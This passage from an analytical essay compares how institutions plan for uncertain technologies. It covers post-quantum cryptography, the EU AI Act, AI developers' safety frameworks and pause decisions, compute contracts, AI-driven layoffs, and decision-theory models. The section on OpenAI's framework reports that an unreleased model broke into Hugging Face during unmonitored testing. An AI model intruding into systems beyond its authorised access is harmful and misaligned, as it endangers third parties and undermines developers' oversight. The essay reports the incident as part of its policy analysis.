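CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It advises organisations to use hybrids and to build systems whose cryptography they can replace quickly. A hybrid offers less protection than it did in 2019, because the old half may contain one of the undisclosed faults, but an attacker still has to break both halves. The ability to change methods quickly is useful whichever method fails next. CIRG also wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. HQC would provide one alternative for agreeing on secrets, but NIST had not expected to finish it before 2027.

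CIRG had also asked AI companies to publish which cryptographic methods they had tried and failed to break, because failed attacks are evidence that a method is secure. Soghoian notes a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had stopped the companies' cryptographic research and proposed a "first look" at later findings. This control could keep a dangerous attack from spreading, but would also deprive outside cryptographers of evidence about the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

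Migration was well advanced in some places and barely begun in others. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, but few systems used the new signatures. A user with an up-to-date phone gets the new encryption automatically, but an electricity or water company may have old equipment that nobody can update, and less money to replace it.

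Migration also doesn't protect messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded. A hospital that switched in 2025 protected the records it sent from then on, but anyone who copied its traffic in 2020 still has records encrypted with the old algorithms.

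## Institutions preparing for general-purpose AI, 2021–2026

Unlike cryptographers, who knew which systems they had to replace, lawmakers who wanted to regulate AI in 2021 first had to guess what people would use it for. That April, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most other systems would face light rules or none.

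Sorting programs by purpose works when each program has only one purpose. But a general-purpose model can rank job applicants, write software and answer medical questions, and its developer does not know which of these a customer will choose. The proposal had no chapter on such models, although OpenAI was already selling access to one, GPT-3.

### The European AI Act

EU governments had started drafting rules for general-purpose models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its success made the lack of such rules hard to ignore. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, included a chapter on these models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models from theft, and report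 serious incidents.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to apply because a developer can count the operations before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or add a model below it to the group.

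The duties that the Commission had planned from the beginning were the ones that ran late. The law requires makers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and secure, but makers need technical standards to know which tests will satisfy a regulator. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for those standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). An amending law postponed the duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), six days before the first of them would have applied.

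| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Here too the Commission had proposed a trigger, under which the duties would start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the national governments kept only the dates. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

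In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the duties themselves are excessive. The missing standards justify a delay whether or not that is true. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection.

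The EU's AI Act committed early to a set of categories, with rules that would start applying in stages. The 2021 proposal misjudged the form AI would take, but the mistake did little harm because European lawmaking is slow and the proposal was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared.

### Safety frameworks

Meanwhile, AI developers were writing rules for abilities their models did not yet have. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company named dangerous abilities, said how it would test for them, and listed the safeguards it would need once a model had them. Because these commitments are staged and take effect only when triggered, they spare a company the cost of strict security for models too weak to need it.

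One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. If it could, the company had to introduce filters to block dangerous requests and answers. It also had to guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, more closely against theft. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced these safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was.

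Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters, but found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish.

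Because evidence of danger can be slow to arrive, Google DeepMind sets a warning level below each threshold. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks, and the company said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. A warning level gives the company time to respond only if models improve gradually enough to leave a delay between reaching the warning level and the threshold. The company has also added thresholds as it thought of new dangers, including one in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

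### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed that language. It argued that one company could not achieve some of the planned security alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It also believed that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

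In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note another reason Anthropic gave in the policy for rewriting it. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very burdensome response. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but partly came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. But Anthropic chooses the goals and mostly grades itself, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

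The new policy came at a convenient time for Anthropic. The old one would have required the company to explain publicly how it was controlling the risks if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling out such a capability was getting harder. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

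The company reached the higher threshold within nine months. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it stated in its stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than by what current models had done. Five days earlier, METR, an outside evaluator, had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements lag behind, though outsiders can hardly check the forecast. Meeting the threshold also had mild consequences, since the policy mainly committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its own list.

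On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). The delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei also proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself.

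Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and no published trigger required it. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would delay even with a written promise to do so, but it did so without one. Anthropic alone decides when conditions are good enough to resume, however, so outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

Critics wanted much more. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Some researchers who broke with Anthropic accuse it of pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that halting development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

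### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's written rule was stricter. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model was Critical if, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. At the Critical level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

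In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a second reason for the rewrite. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

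OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Thresholds have the same weakness when they trigger safeguards only after a company has recognised the danger. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its more capable models, so it doesn't have to guess which of them is dangerous. The monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing.

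On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. Customers were using Astra that autumn. The trigger had worked, in that OpenAI stopped valuable work and told the public why. But the company wrote its standard for Critical models only after it had one, when the finished product was waiting for release.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics had also objected to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's old policy had a similar clause. If every developer has one, a single careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. Who applies OpenAI's rules is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July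 2026, which OpenAI denies.

### Data-centre contracts

The same companies have committed enormous sums to computing long before they know how much of it they can sell. They need chips to train models and to run them for customers, and they reserve capacity early because data centres take years to build. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

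That comes to more than $100 billion a year until 2030. *Fortune* reported in December that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic would therefore need roughly twice the current revenue of OpenAI, its main competitor, just to cover these bills.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that it pays only as the three companies deliver that capacity. Anthropic is therefore protected if a data centre opens late, but it must still pay for delivered capacity if customer demand comes later than expected.

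Anthropic owns very little of the equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that other companies can finance the buildings because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. If demand came late, Anthropic's shareholders would lose first. If the company could not pay, its landlords and their lenders would be left with buildings without a tenant, much as lenders to the fibre companies were left with cables.

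Some of the electricity contracts run for 20 years and the chip leases for five, so Anthropic could still owe 15 years of payments for power when a chip lease ends. Electricity is easier to repurpose because factories and households can use it, whereas a five-year-old AI chip has few other uses and competes with much better chips.

Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it can shift work if one design falls behind. This parallel development hedges against relying on the wrong chip design, but it does not help if customers are scarce.

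The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Like fibre carriers in 2001, sellers could fill all of their new capacity and still earn less than before if prices fell far enough, in this case by more than 78 percent.

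AI companies have better evidence of demand than the carriers had, because customers already pay them tens of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it was a year earlier. But according to The Next Web, it also lost $10.9 billion, before certain costs, on revenue of $10 billion. One year's growth doesn't show whether its customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the service in time for bills due in 2030.

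### Staff cuts ahead of the technology

Some employers also committed early by cutting staff because of what AI may soon do. In December 2025, the management researchers Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world. About 21 percent reported large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2 percent reported large cuts because of AI they were already using. Some of these executives may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors prefer that explanation to weak sales.

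Klarna, a Swedish payments company, mostly stopped hiring in 2023. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It kept the assistant, which went on to handle more work. AI could answer most questions, as Klarna had expected, but the company had misjudged how many customers would still want a person.

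In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced 45 job cuts before it had tracked call volumes for long enough to justify them. It said a new voice system had reduced calls, but the workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. The bank reversed the cuts within a month and apologised.

IBM moved more gradually. In 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to replace about 30 percent of its 26,000 back-office jobs, or 7,800, within five years, and planned to slow or stop hiring for such jobs. By 2025 AI had replaced a few hundred human-resources workers, and the company was employing more programmers and salespeople. A hiring freeze is closer to a staged commitment than a layoff is, because an employer can lift it without finding and retraining dismissed workers.

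Reversals seem to be common. In a 2025 survey by the British company Orgvue, 39 percent of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and more than half of these thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits when employers worry about such mistakes.

The best measure of how well AI can replace paid workers shows why job cuts in 2024 and 2025 were premature, and why later ones may not be. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent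 of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's Astra.

An employer who dismissed designers in early 2025 may therefore have acted only a few years too early. Even at 41 percent, somebody has to check every project and redo 59 out of 100. The index also excludes work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which is a large part of most jobs, as hospitals that still need radiologists have found.

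Young workers may be bearing much of the harm. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. The records cannot show whether employers hired fewer of them because AI was doing the work or because they expected it to. If employers were acting on expectation, those whose forecasts prove wrong will be short of experienced staff in ten years, and the young people they didn't hire will have missed the start of a career.

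### Public institutes and reporting laws

Some governments have spent modest sums on finding out what AI can do. Britain set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute. Its staff test new models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. They repeat similar tests over time so the government can see a trend. At the start of 2024, the models they tested completed about a tenth of cybersecurity tasks meant for an apprentice, and by late 2025 they completed about half.

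The institute is mostly a useful investment whether or not AI advances quickly. If it does, ministers hear about it from people who do not sell it. If progress stalls, the government still has experts who can test the systems it buys, and the institute's testing software is free for anyone to use. However, the institute depends on developers for access and cannot stop them from releasing a model.

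American states have made some disclosure compulsory. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

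These laws largely let developers set the thresholds and safeguards, so legislators did not have to predict which dangers would matter. The European Commission had tried to predict them in 2021. In California, an agency also reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes. The reports should be useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly, and preparing them costs little compared with training a model.

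It is too early to know whether the laws change what developers do. Once a state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic already keeps one document for its legal obligations and another for its more ambitious policy. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers and 0.002 percent for OpenAI.

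## Comparing the planning stances across the cases

Most of the older cases have outcomes we can compare, but nobody will know for some years whether the AI contracts, laws and staff cuts of the mid-2020s suited the technology that arrives. The labels are simplifications, since most institutions mixed several stances and made more than one mistake.

| Case | Stance | Main error | Who paid | What kept its value |
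|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime bomb project | Parallel development | None in the basic forecast | American taxpayers | Gas process for enriching uranium |
| American reactors | Early commitment | Cost and demand | Manufacturers, electricity customers, bondholders | Completed reactors |
| British gas-cooled reactors | Early commitment | Cost and form | Taxpayers and electricity customers | Reactors that outlasted their planned lives |
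| French light-water reactors | Early commitment to a type already running abroad | Demand | State electricity company | The reactors |
| Fast breeders | Stages that tested only the technology | Demand | Taxpayers and electricity customers | Little |
| Concorde | Early commitment with no exit | Cost and demand | British and French taxpayers | Little |
| Boeing 747 | Early commitment to a convertible design | Timing of demand | Boeing and its workers | An aircraft for passengers or freight |
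| Interactive computing | Useful-either-way investment | Small | American taxpayers | Time-sharing and the ARPANET |
| Fifth Generation | Stages that tested only the technology | Form | Japanese taxpayers | Trained engineers |
| General Motors' robots | Early commitment | Timing | Shareholders and workers | Welding and painting robots |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Strict rules, loosened in steps | Danger overestimated | Researchers who had to wait | Practice of matching safeguards to risk |
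| Lilly's human insulin | Staged commitment | Expected shortage never came | Nobody lost much | The product |
| "Life sciences" mergers | Early commitment | Form | Shareholders | Seed companies |
| Fibre-optic networks | Early commitment | Timing of demand | Investors, lenders, workers | Trenches and empty pipes |
| Kodak | Slow, partial change | Form | Shareholders, workers, pensioners | The chemical business it had spun off |
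| Argo and Cruise | Early commitment | Timing | Shareholders of the carmakers | Engineers, moved to driver assistance |
| Waymo | Early funding, staged expansion | Small | Alphabet | A working taxi service |
| New internet cryptography | Parallel development, then early replacement | Form | Agencies and companies | The new standards |

### Patterns and exceptions

In most of these cases the technology worked. Reactors made electricity, Concorde crossed the Atlantic and the fibres carried data. The planners misjudged its cost, how many people would buy it, or which version would win. Engineers can often build a prototype to test whether a machine works, but a utility has no such test for how much electricity its region will use in ten years.

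This helps to explain the mixed record of staged commitment. Staging saves money only if a stage can reveal the problem most likely to occur. Lilly mainly needed to know how well Genentech's process worked, and its benchmarks measured that. The stages of the breeder and Fifth Generation programmes could not show whether anyone would need the result.

Several early commitments succeeded partly through luck, but also because the planners had reduced the number of guesses that had to be right. The wartime bomb project had a customer who would pay almost any price. France chose a family of reactors that American utilities were already running. Boeing gave the 747 a second market, though the company still nearly went bankrupt. Waymo had a parent company that could cover its losses while it expanded a few cities at a time.

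France's experience suggests that staging is not always better. If the government had ordered two reactors and waited to see how they ran, it would have lost much of the benefit of building in series. But it would also have ended up with fewer surplus reactors, so the case for ordering many at once is weaker than France's low dependence on oil might suggest.

The people who chose a plan often did not pay for it, but risking their own money did not always make planners careful. Investors in fibre networks risked theirs on a growth rate that they could have disproved with simple arithmetic. An outsider with the power to refuse more money seems to have been a better safeguard. Congress had to approve funding for the American supersonic airliner every year, and it stopped the project, while the ministers responsible for Concorde were bound by a treaty.

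After a forecast failed, the least specialised resources, such as engineers, laboratories and trenches, usually kept the most value. Completed reactors are a large exception because, although a reactor has only one use, people still wanted electricity long afterwards.

Waiting did cities very little harm when driverless cars came late. It did much more harm to British AI research, because a country that stops training people needs years to start again.

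### Rival routes

The 1961 version of Richard Nelson's theory of parallel development explains how starting with two prototypes can make development cheaper than starting with one. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's example of a fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60 percent chance that it is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

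With one prototype, the expected cost is $10 million, plus 40 percent of $50 million, plus 60 percent of $100 million, which comes to $90 million. The plane takes 58 months on average. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 36 percent, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the average time to about 51 months. A third prototype raises the expected cost to about $91 million, but is still worth building if the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved.

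Scherer points out that Nelson ignored the Air Force's option of building one prototype, dropping it if it was poor and trying another, up to three in all. That would cost only $80.4 million on average but take almost 66 months. Parallel development is therefore mainly a way to finish sooner by spending more, and it makes most sense when the finished product is very valuable.

Backing several methods also protects planners when their favourite fails. In December 1941, experts on the bomb project considered centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning, one of the two most promising methods. The project could not get them to work and cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year. If it had backed only centrifuges, it might have lost that year.

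Pursuing rival routes does not help if demand fails. Scherer also notes that the case for trying designs one after another grows stronger if each attempt teaches engineers how to improve the next.

### The value of waiting

Economists who study irreversible investment ask when to spend money that can't be recovered. Pindyck imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

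At 10 percent interest, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building it now gains $300. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price has gone up. In that case, it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650 and gains $850. Half the time it builds nothing, so the average gain is $425, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. Building at once would be better only if the factory cost less than $642.

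*The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 study, found that under ordinary assumptions a firm may do best to wait until the benefits of an investment are twice its cost. Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, treat the choice of when to invest as a trade-off between a larger net benefit and an earlier one.

Waiting was good advice for the American utilities of 1972, which could have watched the cost of reactors already under construction. It is less help to whoever builds first. The price of widgets changes whether or not the firm builds, but nobody could learn the cost of a thousand-megawatt reactor until somebody had built one, so there would have been no evidence if every utility had waited for it. Waiting also loses its advantage if the firm's patent is about to expire.

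### Technologies that are hard to correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, was more worried about societies that wait too long. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain the problem he described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

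Collingridge advised planners to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He distrusted large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and found these features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. A utility that buys small gas turbines one at a time is following his advice.

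He also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth and build for it. The extra supply then encourages people to use more, which seems to prove the forecast right. Demand does not always follow, though. American electricity demand slowed in 1974 despite the reactors on order, and extra capacity on the Swiss academic network had no lasting effect on the growth of its traffic.

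A planner who insists on small units gives up economies of scale. Some products cannot be made in small units at all. Boeing, for example, could not have built part of a 747 to test the market. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

People sometimes learn about a technology's risks in time to control them. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates what makes a risk hard to understand from what makes it hard to control. Recombinant DNA shows why this distinction is useful. Biologists soon learned more about the risk, and they had set rules before many companies depended on the technique.

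### Planning without a forecast

Nelson's and Pindyck's methods require at least rough probabilities. Planners who have none they trust can use robust decision making, which Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes as using computers to test plans against a great many possible futures instead of predicting one.

Robalino and Lempert did this for climate policy in a 2000 study, which *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) summarises. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for efficient technology, and the two together. They used a computer search to pick 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions, then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret. The combined policy was preferable to the tax alone if it was reasonably likely both that climate change would do serious damage and that new technology would get better or cheaper as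 more people adopted it. Politicians could use that result without agreeing on exact odds.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that the method depends on probabilities after all. If analysts prefer a plan because it does well in 90 percent of their futures, they seem to be treating those futures as about equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer. They also ask why a planner should accept a plan that is good enough in most futures instead of looking for the most robust one.

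Assumption-based planning, another RAND method, starts from a plan that already exists. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) developed it for the US Army in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out the important ones that could fail. They choose signposts, events that would warn of such a failure. Then they decide what they can do to keep each assumption true and what to do now in case it fails anyway.

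Shell did something similar before deciding on a platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas would stay expensive, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners worked out how the Soviet Union might open up to the West and listed people who might lead the change, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends on it. The shortage of animal insulin that Lilly expected turned out not to be load-bearing, while the shortage of uranium that the breeder programmes expected was.

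Dewar admits that planners cannot foresee every way a plan might fail, and that it is hard to count surprises that never happened. Even when planners find an assumption, they may not act on it in time. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the boom would go on. The planner agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly considered one.

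### A worked example

Suppose a firm is preparing for a technology that will come either early or late. It can commit now, go in stages or wait, with these net results in millions of dollars:

| Stance | Early arrival | Late arrival | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 200 | −100 | 100 |
| Stage | 120 | −20 | 80 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 180 |

Let *p* be the chance of early arrival. The expected value of each stance is its early result times *p*, plus its late result times 1 − *p*:

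- commit: 300*p* − 100
- stage: 140*p* − 20
- wait: 20*p*

Staging beats waiting when *p* is above 1/6, and committing beats staging when *p* is above 1/2. If the firm is confident that *p* is between 20 and 45 percent, it should go in stages and does not need a more precise forecast.

Comparing regrets, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best possible result, also favors staging. If the technology comes early, the best result is 200, so a firm that waited falls 180 short and one that staged falls 80 short. If it comes late, the best result is 0, and a firm that committed falls 100 short. A firm that had no idea of *p* and wanted to minimize its greatest regret would therefore choose staging.

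Now suppose that early arrival also does 300 of harm to anyone who is unprepared. Commitment averts all of it, staging averts two thirds, and waiting averts none. If the technology comes early, the results are now 200, 20 and −280, and the expected values become:

- commit: 300*p* − 100
- stage: 40*p* − 20
- wait: −280*p*

Staging now beats waiting when *p*, the chance of early arrival, is above 1/16, and commitment beats staging when it is above about 0.31. A 7 percent chance therefore justifies the first step but is far too low to justify full commitment. An institution can expect a change to come late and still be right to prepare for it. Usually it will lose the 20 it spent, and critics who know the outcome will call the money wasted.

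The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the harm were 3,000, staging would be worthwhile at a chance of less than 1 percent, and full commitment at about 7 percent. A large enough estimate of harm can justify almost any expense, so planners should examine that estimate as critically as the technology's expected date.

Minimising the greatest regret works badly in such cases. With a harm of 300, the greatest regrets are 100 for commitment, 180 for staging and 480 for waiting. The rule now favours full commitment even if the chance of early arrival is one in a thousand, because it takes no account of probability. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge in their RAND study that the rule can overreact to unlikely disasters.

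The example also assumes the firm has committed to the right thing. Suppose instead that the technology comes in an unexpected form. Early commitment then averts only half the harm, while a firm that went in stages can change direction and still avert two thirds. In that case, commitment beats staging only if the chance of early arrival is above 73 percent.

### Evidence that comes too late

Staging doesn't help if the evidence arrives after the last moment to act. In the example, the firm would end up with the same result as waiting, less the 20 it spent on the first stage. The only sensible choices would be waiting and commitment, and commitment would be better if the chance of early arrival were above 36 percent, or above 17 percent with the harm of 300. Both thresholds are lower than before, so a firm that commits early to something with a long lead time may be no more optimistic than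 one that has time to go in stages.

Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners ask how soon an assumption could fail, whether they would get a warning, and how long their response would take. They can safely wait if the warning would leave enough time to respond, or if they could respond quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

How quickly an institution can correct a mistake can depend on whether it acted too early or too late. Hospitals could quickly cut radiology training if software took over the work, but they could not quickly make up for cutting it too soon.

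### An unfair sample

Concorde and Kodak are famous partly because they failed badly. A company that takes a small first step and quietly stops gives historians little to write about. Suppose 100 firms commit early and 30 fail. If historians write about 27 of the failures but only seven of the successes, their readers will see a failure rate of nearly 80 percent instead of 30. Missed opportunities are even harder to count, because historians rarely write about companies that didn't act, such as a drug company that never contacted Genentech.

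Some of the cases are also closely related. American, British and French planners all expected electricity use to grow quickly, and the same oil shock upset their forecasts. Their reactor programmes are therefore weaker evidence than three independent mistakes would be.

Even a well-documented outcome has many causes. General Motors lost customers while it was buying robots, but it was also competing with companies that built better cars. Institutions also tend to commit early when a project is too large to divide, so comparing early commitments with staged ones partly means comparing hard projects with easier ones.

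Hindsight makes some signposts, such as uranium prices for breeder planners, look more obvious than they were. In 1974, just after the oil shock, planners could reasonably fear a shortage of any fuel. Planners would be easier to judge fairly if they wrote down their main assumptions and triggers at the start.

Dewar and colleagues warn that even following one plan for years proves little about the method behind it unless somebody carries out a competing plan at the same time. General Motors came close to such a comparison in the 1980s with its robot plant at Hamtramck and its joint venture at Fremont, but the two plants had different workers and built different cars.

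## How far the historical record applies to AI

In 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI, whereas a reactor could not help to design the next one. If that share keeps growing, planners may have much less time to act on clear evidence than the utilities and telephone companies had. But most uses of AI still require other organisations to change how they work, and the older cases show how long that can take.

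### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

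The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, sharply changed its forecast dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4 percent. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

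The group supports these dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on the same company's recent progress and its staff's estimates.

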